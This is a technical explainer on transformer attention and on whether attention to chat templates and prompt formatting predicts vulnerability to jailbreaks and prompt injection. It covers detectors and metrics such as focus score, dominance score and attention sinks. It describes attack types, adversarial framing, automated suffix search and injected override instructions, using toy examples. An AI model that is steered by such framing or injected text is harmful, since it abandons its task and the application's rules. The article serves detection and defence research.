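# Attention to Prompt Formatting and Susceptibility to Adversarial Prompts in Language Models

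## Attention, prompt formatting and adversarial prompts

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Most are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The central part of a transformer is attention, a calculation that gives each piece of the text so far a numerical weight, which sets how much that piece contributes to the next step. Anyone with access to a model's internals can read these weights, and researchers have asked whether they indicate when an adversarial prompt will work. An adversarial prompt is an input designed to make a model do something its training or instructions are meant to prevent. Much of this research concerns the weights on a prompt's formatting, meaning the markers, layout, directives or style that shape a request without being the request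 itself.

### One token through a transformer

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. *Key Concepts*, in the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, gives the example of "tokenization", which becomes "token" and "ization". As a rule of thumb, an English token is three or four characters long. The model then represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers it learned in training. The original transformer used 512 numbers per token, and large models can use tens of thousands.

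When a language model processes the sentence "The cup fell because it was full", it represents the token "it" as a vector, and each layer adds its own output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all the layers exchange information through it. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

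A layer starts with attention, which several units called heads compute in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector of "it" by a learned matrix to get a query. It multiplies the vectors of "The", "cup", "fell", "because" and "it" by two more matrices to get a key and a value for each token. The head then takes the dot product of the query with every key (multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results) to get a score for each token. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. Vaswani and colleagues point out that without this division, scores would tend to grow with d and make training harder.

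A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights. For a head at position t, the weight on position i is

$$a_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

where q is a query and k a key. Exponentials are always positive and the denominator is their total, so the weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Add a fourth token with a score of 2 and the first weight drops to 0.40, although nothing about the first token has changed. Weights are shares of a fixed total, and a longer prompt means more tokens among which to divide it.

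The causal mask stops the sum at position t by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity. Those positions then get zero weight, so "it" can't receive information from "was" or "full".

The head now adds up the values in proportion to their weights, multiplies the sum by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. In the notation of *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), slightly simplified, the contribution is

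$$\Big(\sum_{i\le t} a_{t,i}\,v_i\Big)W_O$$

If most of the weight falls on "cup", the head adds information from "cup" to the vector at "it". That information depends on the values v and the matrix W_O, neither of which enters the formula for the head's weights. Elhage and colleagues emphasize this separation between where a head takes information from and what it moves. For example, a head that gives a token a weight of 0.6 moves almost nothing from it if the token's value vector is close to zero.

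After attention, a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that the MLP works only on the current position, whereas attention heads draw on the current position and all earlier ones. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that heads mainly route and combine information across positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts. A layer's attention weights don't show what its MLP does with the information it receives from attention.

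The same two steps repeat in every layer, and GPT-3 has 96 layers. By the upper layers, the vector at "cup" holds much more than the word "cup", because attention heads in lower layers have added information from other positions. A large attention weight on a token in an upper layer is therefore a weight on whatever information has collected at that position. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it and starts again.

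Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, treat each attention weight as a direct indication of how important an input is, but other researchers dispute this. Any statement about attention to part of a prompt also depends on which heads, layers and positions researchers count, because a prompt of 100 tokens gives a single head 5,050 weights, and a model may have a thousand heads or more.

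### Inside a chat template

After pretraining, a language model just continues text. To turn it into a chatbot, developers train it further on conversations in a fixed format, called a chat template, which the software running the model has to reproduce. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that a chat is still one sequence of tokens, in which the template wraps each message in markers that show whose it is. The usual roles are "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. Models trained from the same base model can use different markers, and using the wrong ones makes performance much worse.

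Suppose a cooking site gives its chatbot the standing instruction "Answer briefly", and a visitor types "How long should I boil an egg?" In a format like Qwen's, the model receives the following sequence, with the markers described here in words.

| Order | What the sequence contains | Segment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A marker that opens a message, and the role name "system" | Template tokens |
| 2 | "Answer briefly." | System message |
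| 3 | A marker that closes the message, a marker that opens the next one, and the role name "user" | Template tokens |
| 4 | "How long should I boil an egg?" | Request |
| 5 | A marker that closes the message, a marker that opens the next one, and the role name "assistant" | Template region |

The term "template region" comes from *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025), where it means the template tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. These tokens are the same for every request, but their vectors differ because the causal mask lets attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The tokens in row 5 come after the question about the egg, so heads can copy information from the question to them. The tokens in rows 1 and 3 come before the question and can't hold any information about it, which is why Leong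 and colleagues leave the opening part of the template out of their analysis.

The position also matters because the model computes the first token of its reply from the vector at the last token of the prompt, which in this example is in the template region. Information from the question can reach that vector only through attention, either directly or through tokens in between. So a large attention weight from the last position to the template region does not by itself show whether the head is picking up only a role marker or information about the question that earlier layers stored there.

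Some templates have no special tokens to mark the start of the reply. According to Qwen, the default template for its thinking-only model adds both role markers and the tag that opens the model's written reasoning there.

### Four senses of formatting

"Formatting" can refer to at least four things in this literature, and a finding about one need not carry over to the others.

Template tokens are the markers just described. The developer fixes them, and in an ordinary chat window the user never sees them.

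Punctuation and layout include line breaks, capitals, bullet points, colons, and the letters in front of multiple-choice options. The prompt writer controls these. The *chat templates* guide for lm-evaluation-harness, a tool for testing language models, describes layout and template as separate settings. The layout setting arranges the question and its answer options, and the template setting wraps the result in the model's conversation structure.

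Output-format directives are instructions about the form of the answer, such as "Give the boiling time as JSON" (a notation for structured data) or "reply in a single sentence". They are written in ordinary words, so they count as formatting only in the sense that they concern the answer's form and not its subject.

Literary style is the manner of the request itself. The visitor could ask about the egg in a sonnet.

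These differences affect what researchers can measure. Template tokens are in known positions, so the attention weights on them are easy to add up. An output-format directive is usually a phrase that can be marked by hand. Layout is harder to isolate because tokenizers often merge a space or punctuation mark with its neighbour. Literary style may have no separate tokens to mark. In a sonnet that asks how to boil eggs, the same words form both the sonnet and the request, so researchers can only test whether the overall pattern of weights differs between verse and prose.

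### Jailbreaks, injections and framing

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a jailbreak as an attack by a system's main user that aims to get around restrictions on the model's output, for example by circumventing its refusals. For example, developers might train a bookshop's chatbot to refuse to give away the ending of any detective novel. A prompt that gets it to name the murderer anyway would be a jailbreak.

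Prompt injection exploits a different weakness. Applications combine text from sources that deserve different degrees of trust, and as NIST notes, a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. Suppose the bookshop's chatbot is summarising customer reviews, and one reviewer has included a sentence telling it to write about pancakes. The injection works if the chatbot writes a pancake recipe instead of a summary. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection because the attacker controls a document and never talks to the model. Its wider definition also covers users who try to override an application's instructions directly. The pancake recipe breaks no rule that the model learned in training, but it replaces the task the application gave the model.

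Adversarial framing is a technique that can serve either purpose. The attacker keeps the aim of the request but changes its setting, by making it part of a story, giving the model a role to play or writing it in an unusual style. In the bookshop, someone might present the question about the murderer as part of a fairy tale. NIST gives mismatched generalisation as one explanation for such attacks, meaning that the input is unlike anything in the model's safety training but still well within what the model can understand. This explanation links formatting to susceptibility, since an odd style or layout is an easy way to make a request look unfamiliar. Some attackers instead search automatically for strings of characters that have the desired effect, and these need not read like prose.

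### Success rates, probes and AUROC

The attack success rate is the fraction of adversarial prompts that produce the forbidden behaviour. If 30 prompts out of 100 get the chatbot to reveal an ending, the rate is 30%. Two studies can report very different rates for the same attack on the same model just because they use different judges, human or automated, or allow a different number of tries per prompt. One judge might count a vague hint about the butler as revealing the ending, while another might not. The number of tries matters because models usually pick their tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. If every try had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten tries would be 97%.

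A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal numbers to find out what information those numbers contain. For example, they might train one on the attention weights from a thousand prompts, each labelled "attack" or "harmless", and test it on new prompts. Barez and colleagues warn that high accuracy shows the information is present but not that the model uses it, because a representation can contain information from earlier processing that no later step uses. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the property of interest. A common safeguard is to train a second probe on random labels and compare its accuracy with that of the first.

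Researchers often report a detector's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of attacks the detector catches against the share of harmless inputs it flags by mistake, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless inputs score 0.6 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75.

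A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms, because AUROC doesn't account for how rare attacks are. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, only about 8% of the prompts it flags will be attacks.

### What "predict" can mean

The question of whether attention predicts susceptibility combines at least three separate questions. Susceptibility here means how likely a given model is to change its behaviour under a given adversarial prompt, so it depends on both the model and the prompt. NIST makes a related distinction between attacks that work on a single model and attacks that transfer to others.

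- **Detection:** does attention reveal that an attack is present? The comparison is between attacks and harmless prompts.
- **Forecasting:** does attention show whether this attack will succeed on this model? The comparison is between attacks that work and attacks that fail.
- **Ranking models:** does attention tell which models are easier to attack? The comparison is between models.

A detector that identifies attacks well may be useless for predicting which attacks will succeed. For example, if a detector gave 500 attacks a score of 1 and 500 harmless prompts a score of 0, its AUROC for detection would be 1. If only 50 of the attacks succeeded, they would have the same score as the 450 that failed, so the AUROC for telling successes from failures would be 0.5, which is chance. The difference between the successful and failed attacks may arise in the MLPs, or in what the attention heads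 copy rather than where they copy it from.

The choice of comparison group can hide this. Comparing the 50 successful attacks with all 950 other prompts, including harmless ones, gives an AUROC of 0.76 for the same detector. This looks like a moderate ability to predict success, but it comes entirely from the harmless prompts, which could not have counted as successful attacks.

High detection scores can also be misleading. If all the attacks in a dataset are poems and all the harmless prompts are prose, a probe can score very well by learning to recognise verse, and it would then flag a harmless poem as an attack. A fair test needs harmless prompts in the same style as the attacks.

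Attention weights can support a forecast of whether a model will refuse or comply only if they are measured over the prompt, before the model generates the first token of its reply. Once the reply begins, the weights would differ anyway because a refusal and a compliant answer consist of different tokens.

Ranking models by susceptibility requires another kind of evidence. An attention-based detector could identify attacks equally well in two models, even if those attacks succeed 5% of the time on one and 60% on the other. Raw attention weights are also hard to compare across models, which differ in their templates, tokenizers and number of heads. Each model supplies one data point, however many prompts it receives, so an experiment with ten thousand prompts and four models has a sample of four.

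## Measuring how much attention a prompt segment receives

Researchers need a single number to compare attention to formatting across prompts or models. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 1,024 attention heads, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces about five million attention weights. Studies reduce these weights to one number in different ways, and two sensible methods can rank the same two segments differently.

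### Positions, sums and heads

Research on attacks usually measures attention from the last token of the prompt, where the model computes the first token of its reply. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) does this to detect prompt injections, and *Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) does it to study jailbreaks.

Averaging over all positions in the prompt would give a different figure. If a formatting directive starts at token 82 of 100, the causal mask sets its weight to zero at the 81 positions before it, so the average will be low however much attention the directive gets afterwards. If attention is measured from the tokens of the reply, those tokens also receive a share, so the prompt's total falls below 1 and changes as the reply grows.

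With the position fixed, the simplest measure is the attention share, which is the sum of the weights on a segment. For a segment S, the last prompt position n, and head h in layer ℓ, it is

$$p_S^{(\ell,h)}=\sum_{i\in S}a_{n,i}^{(\ell,h)}$$

Suppose that someone writes a long question about boiling eggs and adds a ten-token directive about the form of the answer. One head, at the last position, might distribute its attention like this:

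| Segment | Tokens | Attention share (sum) | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token, a sink | 1 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| Request | 80 | 0.24 | 0.003 |
| Formatting directive | 10 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| Other template tokens | 9 | 0.10 | 0.011 |

The request gets four times as much attention as the formatting when measured by the sum, but half as much when measured by the mean. The sum is the natural measure of how much of the head's attention goes to a segment, though it tends to be larger for longer segments. The mean shows whether a typical formatting token gets more attention than a typical request token, but not how attention is distributed within a segment. The formatting's mean would still be 0.006 if a single colon had the whole 0.06 and the other nine formatting tokens had nothing.

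This is one head out of perhaps a thousand, and the results for different heads also need combining. Suppose 1,000 heads have a formatting share of 0.01 and another 24 have a share of 0.80. The mean over all heads is 0.03, which suggests that the model gives the formatting almost no attention, while the maximum is 0.80. The maximum depends on a single head and tends to be higher in models with more heads, because there are more chances for an extreme value.

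*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes averaging attention weights over heads as an unreliable way to estimate which tokens influenced an output. Its method instead treats each head's weights as a separate feature, and learns how much each head should count by removing parts of the context and measuring the effect on the output. The resulting estimates are about as good as those from methods that need many removals for every new prompt, and they require much less computation. Attention weights evidently contain usable information about influence, but a plain average loses much of it.

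### Attention rate and focus score

Attention share describes a single prompt. To describe how an attack changes it, Hu and colleagues divide the share that a harmful request gets inside the attack by the share it gets when it stands alone:

$$\text{attention rate}^{(\ell,h)}=\frac{p_{\text{request, inside the attack}}^{(\ell,h)}}{p_{\text{request, alone}}^{(\ell,h)}}$$

If the question about a detective novel's murderer receives a 0.40 share of attention on its own and 0.10 inside a fairy tale, its attention rate is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. Hu and colleagues compute this rate for every head and layer and examine the distribution, including its median. But the ratio ignores the size of the change. A head whose share drops from 0.004 to 0.002 has a rate of 0.5, and so does a head whose share drops from 0.40 to 0.20, although the second change is a hundred times larger. If most heads put nearly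 all their weight on a sink, tiny changes can dominate the median.

The focus score is a measure for prompt injection. It tracks attention to the application's original instruction, on the theory that an injected instruction draws attention away from it. Hung and colleagues average the instruction's share over a set H of selected heads:

$$FS=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{(\ell,h)\in H}p_{\text{instruction}}^{(\ell,h)}$$

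To select the heads, they take 30 generated sentences and make a second version of each with a simple override instruction added. For each head they calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the instruction's share over the normal and the attacked versions, and keep the head if

$$\mu_{\text{normal}}-4\sigma_{\text{normal}}>\mu_{\text{attack}}+4\sigma_{\text{attack}}$$

A head whose attention to the instruction has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.02 on normal sentences, and of 0.20 and 0.03 on attacked ones, passes because 0.42 (four standard deviations below the first mean) is greater than 0.32 (four above the second). The test is strict, and left only 19 heads in one newer model and 12 in another when Gupta and Tembey (2026) applied it in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*. It also discards any head whose attention to the instruction rises under attack. Kawasaki and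 Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, point out that although Hung and colleagues call their method training-free, it uses a set of training examples to choose the heads.

The formula in the paper and the formula in the software are different. The paper describes a plain sum over the instruction, as above. The public code on Hugging Face can also divide by the attention that goes to the instruction and the data together, and the detector's default setting uses this version:

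$$FS_{\text{code}}=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{(\ell,h)\in H}\frac{p_{\text{instruction}}^{(\ell,h)}}{p_{\text{instruction}}^{(\ell,h)}+p_{\text{data}}^{(\ell,h)}}$$

Kawasaki and Lee noticed the discrepancy and followed the code, and Gupta and Tembey use the ratio too.

The plain sum and the ratio can give quite different results. Suppose that, on a harmless prompt, a head puts 0.24 of its attention on the instruction, 0.06 on the data and the rest elsewhere. The plain sum is 0.24 and the ratio is 0.80. If both segments lose half their attention to the first token, the plain sum drops to 0.12 while the ratio stays at 0.80. If the data's share instead doubles at the first token's expense, the plain sum stays at 0.24 but the ratio falls to 0.67. By default, the code counts any score of 0.5 or below as an attack. That threshold makes sense for the ratio, but with the plain sum it would flag this harmless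 prompt. Anyone comparing focus scores from two papers therefore has to check which formula each used.

### Dilution

Because attention weights sum to 1, any added text takes attention away from the text already there. Write E for the sum of the exponentiated scores of all tokens in a prompt, and E_S for the part that belongs to segment S. The segment's share is E_S/E. If filler adds another amount E_F, the share becomes

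$$\frac{E_S}{E+E_F}$$

When the filler receives as much total attention as the original prompt, E_F equals E and the share halves, whether the filler is a shopping list, a poem or an attack. Under these conditions, a harmless doubling of the prompt would also produce an attention rate of 0.5.

The calculation assumes that the original tokens' scores stay the same. In a real model they shift somewhat, because the filler changes the last position's vector, and therefore its queries, in all but the lowest layers. In many models the scores also depend on the distance between tokens. Sinks reduce the dilution too. If the original tokens in the egg prompt have a total weight of 1 before normalization, 100 filler tokens that each score the same as a typical request token add 0.30. The request's share of attention is multiplied by 0.77, falling from 0.24 to 0.18. The prompt has doubled in length,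 but the request loses less than half its share because the filler doesn't contain a second sink.

The jailbreak data of Hu and colleagues show signs of dilution. The attack they studied most closely appends 60 tokens to a harmful request and then improves those tokens by automated search. In Google's Gemma2-9B-It, the median attention rate was already about 0.8 at the start of the search, so the request had typically lost about a fifth of its attention before the search had made the added tokens effective. Since the number of added tokens stays at 60 throughout, their length can't explain any further decline. A rate measured after an attack should therefore be compared with the rate for ordinary text of the same length, not with 1.

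Dividing by length is only a partial correction, because the mean per token also falls as the prompt grows and so can't be compared between short and long prompts. Multiplying the mean by the number of tokens in the prompt fixes this. The result is 1 if a segment gets the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. In the egg prompt, it is 0.3 for the request and 0.6 for the formatting, both below 1 because of the sink.

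Dilution can also affect the ratio version of the focus score. Suppose the 0.06 on the data comes from a short review. If the application then loads a harmless review ten times as long, with the same scores per token, the data term grows tenfold relative to the instruction. The ratio drops from 0.80 to 0.29, far below the threshold, even though the review contains no attack.

### Attention sinks

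The 0.60 on the first token in the example is realistic. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that in a typical prompt almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the start-of-sequence token, a marker with no content of its own. To count sinks, they use the fraction of heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds a threshold ε:

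$$\text{sink rate}=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell,h}\mathbf{1}\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_{t,1}^{(\ell,h)}>\varepsilon\right)$$

Here L is the number of layers, H the number of heads per layer and T the number of tokens, and the bold 1 is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With ε set to 0.8, the sink rate is 46% for Llama 3.1 8B, 73% for 70B and 78% for 405B. The raw attention share of formatting, averaged over heads, could easily be smaller in the larger models just because their sinks receive more attention.

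A head's weights have to sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to it, and a sink is a harmless place to put them. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise puts its weight on the start token. In this head the start token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head adds very little to the residual stream except when there is an apostrophe to process. They also argue that sinks help deep models by limiting how much tokens mix. When they replaced a single word with a near-synonym in Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if they had first removed the start token.

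Research has explained much of how attention sinks form. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token has unusually short keys and values, but still gets high scores because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a few early MLPs give certain tokens extremely large entries, which persist in the residual stream. Normalisation, a rescaling step before attention, then turns these vectors into almost the same vector every time, so their keys barely vary between prompts. Heads whose queries align with that fixed key develop a sink. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds that in Llama-2-7B, the length of the first token's vector and the attention to it both rise sharply at around layer 2. It also cites earlier evidence that sinks persist in sequences of random tokens,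 so a strong sink does not indicate that the text at that position matters.

Sinks are a particular problem for measuring attention to formatting, because the first token is often a template token. In the egg prompt, the template's share of attention is 0.70 with the first token included and 0.10 without it. A claim that a model attends mostly to its chat template could therefore depend entirely on whether the template share includes that token.

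One remedy is to drop the sink and rescale the other weights so that they sum to 1. In the example, this means dividing each by 0.40, which gives the request 0.60, the formatting 0.15 and the other template tokens 0.25. The request still has four times the formatting's share, because rescaling preserves ratios within a prompt, but comparisons between prompts change. Suppose that in a second prompt the sink takes 0.80 and every other segment gets half as much as before. The formatting's raw share falls from 0.06 to 0.03, but its rescaled share is 0.15 in both prompts.

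Whether to exclude the sink depends on the question, and excluding it properly isn't always easy. *Surgery* (2026) defines the sink as the token that gets the most attention from the others, which is usually the first token but can be anywhere. Sink strength also varies between heads. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, it is high in the first head of layer 32 and low in the first head of layer 1. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* finds that the measured sink tends to weaken in longer sequences. A longer prompt can thus shift attention from the sink to other tokens while also spreading it over more tokens.

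*BOS Summary* (2026), which deals with models that process both images and text, cites recent work arguing that the sink contains structured, global information that affects the output. If the same is true of a text model, dropping the sink discards some of that information. Some newer designs also have weaker sinks, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) lists gated attention among the changes that reduce them. A correction developed on one model may therefore be wrong for another.

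### Weighting by what the tokens contribute

A more principled way to handle sinks is to measure what each token adds to the head's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed multiplying the attention weight by the length of the vector that the head would copy from that token:

$$\|a_{t,i}\,f(x_i)\|,\qquad f(x)=(xW_V+b_V)W_O$$

Here x is the token's vector as it enters the layer, W_V and b_V produce the value, W_O is the output matrix, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector.

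They tested this measure on BERT, an earlier language model that reads text in both directions, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT gives large attention weights to full stops, commas and the special tokens that separate passages, but these tokens contribute little by the new measure. For these tokens, larger weights tend to be offset by shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69 for separator tokens and −0.25 for commas and full stops, against −0.06 for other tokens. More frequent words also tend to have shorter vectors.

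This finding matters for formatting because separators and punctuation are formatting in two senses of the word. Attention weights alone would overstate how much these tokens contribute in BERT. But Kobayashi and colleagues did not test a chatbot with a causal mask, and the result may not apply to a chatbot's template tokens, which can hold information copied from the request.

Suppose that in the egg prompt, the vectors from the request have length 2, those from the formatting 0.5, those from the other template tokens 1, and those from the sink 0.05.

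| Segment | Attention share | Share without the sink | Vector length | Share × length | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token, a sink | 0.60 | – | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.030 |
| Request | 0.24 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.006 |
| Formatting directive | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Other template tokens | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.011 |

The request receives 4 times as much attention as the formatting in total, and its contribution is 16 times as large. The average formatting token receives more attention than the average request token but contributes half as much. The sink contributes the same amount as the formatting, although it receives ten times as much attention.

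### The dominance score

Adding up lengths also has a flaw. Two tokens may each contribute a long vector, but the vectors can cancel out if they point in opposite directions. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, account for direction with what they call the dominance score. They use it to compare attack suffixes with other additions to a prompt, including formatting directives.

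The calculation starts with the contribution of a single token through a single head. Leaving out normalisation, the vector that token i adds at position j through head h of a given layer is

$$c_i^{(h)}=a_{j,i}^{(h)}\,f^{(h)}(x_i)$$

where f is the transformation from the formula of Kobayashi and colleagues, who measured the length of this same vector.

Since the layer adds up the outputs of its heads, the contributions of a whole segment S can be added up in the same way, over all its tokens and all heads:

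$$C_S=\sum_{i\in S}\sum_h c_i^{(h)}$$

Doing this for every token up to position j gives the layer's complete attention output, C with no segment label. The last step is to find how much of that output the segment accounts for. Ben-Tov and colleagues take the dot product of the segment's vector with the complete output and divide by the squared length of the complete output:

$$D_S=\frac{C_S\cdot C}{\|C\|^2}$$

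The dot product counts only the part of the segment's vector that lies along the output's direction. If the segments cover the whole prompt, their vectors add up to the complete output. The dot product of the output with itself is its squared length, so the scores sum to 1.

For example, suppose that each vector has two entries, and that the request contributes (3, 2), the formatting (2, −2) and the template (−1, 0). They add up to (4, 0), whose squared length is 16. Their dot products with this sum are 12, 8 and −4, and dividing by 16 gives dominance scores of 0.75, 0.50 and −0.25. The formatting's vector is nearly 80% as long as the request's, but its score is only two thirds as high because its second entry cancels the request's. The template's score is negative because its vector points in the opposite direction to the sum. Scores can also exceed 1, so they aren't shares in the way that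 attention weights are.

Ben-Tov and colleagues calculate the score at the last template token before the reply. To compare types of prompt, they average it over the upper half of the layers. The score avoids most of the problem with sinks, because a sink with a tiny value vector scores near zero and doesn't have to be removed. Dilution also matters less, because filler that contributes little to the output barely changes the scores even when it receives a lot of attention.

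The dominance score measures each segment's share of one layer's attention output, but not how large that output is relative to the rest of the residual stream. A segment with a dominance of 0.9 might therefore account for nearly all of a very small change. The score also doesn't measure what the MLPs do afterwards, or whether the direction of the output is related to refusing or complying.

### Following attention through the layers

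All the measures so far treat each layer separately, and by the upper layers a token's vector contains information from many other tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way to trace attention back to the original input, called attention rollout. For each layer they average the weights over all heads to get a table W, with a row for each receiving position and a column for each source. They mix it half and half with the identity matrix I, which stands for the information that stays in place in the residual stream, and multiply the results layer by layer:

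$$R_\ell=\left(\tfrac12 W_\ell+\tfrac12 I\right)R_{\ell-1},\qquad R_0=I$$

The entry of R for the last position and an input token is the sum, over all paths between them, of the product of the weights along each path.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer model that had to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, for instance after "the key to the cabinets". They measured each input token's importance by replacing it with a placeholder and recording the change in the probability of the right answer. In the top layer, the rank correlation with this measure was 0.29 for raw attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. The improvement was much smaller in a version of BERT trained to classify sentiment, where the correlations with a different, gradient-based measure of importance were 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout.

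Neither of those models had a causal mask, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that with one, rollout will be biased towards early tokens. Suppose there are three tokens, and each position spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the rollout from the third token gives the first and second tokens 0.17 each. After two layers the first has 0.32 and the second 0.24, and after 30 layers the first has more than 99.9%. The first token gains because information can flow from it to every later position but not back. Plain rollout on a chatbot would therefore show very high attention to whatever comes first, which is usually part of the template. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of tokens that each position can attend to.

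*AtMan* (2023), which presents a rival method based on perturbing attention, tested an adapted form of rollout on generative models. Rollout identified the relevant text in a question-answering dataset with a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the rival method. On images, it assigned most of the attention to the last two patches, possibly because of the causal mask. Rollout also ignores value vectors and MLPs, and it assumes that attention and the residual stream contribute equally. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of how attention weights combine, not of how the model's internal vectors actually evolve.

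Barbero and colleagues derive an upper bound on how strongly a small change in an early token can affect a later one. The bound contains a similar sum of products of weights over paths, multiplied by a constant that grows with the number of layers. To keep the bound simple, they ignore how a change in the input alters the weights themselves. Because the sum is part of an upper bound, a large sum allows for a strong influence but doesn't show that there is one.

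### Getting correct weights out of the software

A well-chosen measure can still fail because of the software. The ordinary way to compute attention stores a full table of weights for every head, which comes to 4.3 billion numbers for 1,024 heads and a prompt of 2,048 tokens. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, a guide to its widely used model library, explains that optimised implementations rearrange the calculation to reduce memory traffic. The model's output is the same in principle, but Gupta and Tembey found that these implementations do not return the full tables. They had to use the slower "eager" implementation for the attention-based detector in their comparison, while the other methods could mostly run on optimised code.

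Kawasaki and Lee found that at 2,048 tokens, eager attention raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, whereas a detector that used the model's internal vectors needed 2.2. Measures like the focus score don't need most of that memory because they use only the weights at the last position, about two million numbers for the model with 1,024 heads. Kawasaki and Lee suggest computing only those weights, though they did not build a version that does so.

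Some newer models don't have attention weights in every layer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the two models that Gupta and Tembey studied, is a hybrid that exposes full attention at only ten layers (3, 7, 11 and so on up to 39). The other layers pass information between tokens by a different mechanism, so attention share can't be measured there. An average over "all layers" in this model covers only a quarter of them, and a low share for formatting wouldn't rule out that information from the formatting passed through the other layers.

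The most mundane problem is identifying which tokens belong to each segment. Kawasaki and Lee found an error of this kind in the public code for Attention Tracker. Many chat templates already include the start-of-sequence token in the text they produce, but the code passed this text to a tokenizer that added another by default. The extra token moved every later token one position along, while the code still used the old positions for the instruction and the data. Each segment therefore included the token before it and omitted its own last token. The same default also made the code overestimate the length of each segment by one. Qwen2's template has no explicit start token, so its tokens were not shifted, but the segment lengths were still wrong.

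An error of one token can greatly change a segment's measured share if the neighbouring token is a sink. If the request in the egg prompt came straight after the first token and its boundary mistakenly included that token, the request's share would jump from 0.24 to about 0.84. Kawasaki and Lee fixed the code by turning off the automatic start token. They report only results from the corrected version, so the error's effect on earlier scores is unknown. Gupta and Tembey guard against such mistakes by recording where each segment starts and ends in the text when they build the prompt. They then convert those locations to token positions and check that the tokens, turned back into text, match the intended segment.

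## Whether attention weights explain a model's decision

Researchers can extract attention weights correctly, sum them sensibly and still not know why a model made a particular decision. Three papers from 2019 set out most of the arguments about whether attention weights explain decisions. Their experiments used classifiers much simpler than a chatbot, so only some of the results apply to current language models.

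Much of the dispute is about what an explanation has to achieve. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, while a faithful one reflects what produced the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive without being faithful. Suppose a classifier labels a film review negative and puts its largest attention weight on "waste". This explanation is plausible because a person would point to the same word, but it is faithful only if the classifier relied on "waste", which the weight alone can't establish.

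Tests of faithfulness usually change something and check whether the output responds as the explanation implies. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this a definition with two conditions. The importance scores must predict the effects of a given set of interventions to within a given tolerance, and the interventions must be of a kind that occurred in training. The second condition is needed because deleting words produces odd text, and the output may change for that reason alone.

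### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction. Their main models were BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector h for each word. A single attention layer gives each vector a weight α, and a final layer with parameters θ turns the weighted sum into a prediction. For a yes-or-no task this is

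$$\hat y=\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_t\alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

where σ converts any number into a probability. They used twelve tasks, including judging film reviews, telling hockey posts from baseball posts, finding diabetes in hospital discharge summaries and answering questions about news articles.

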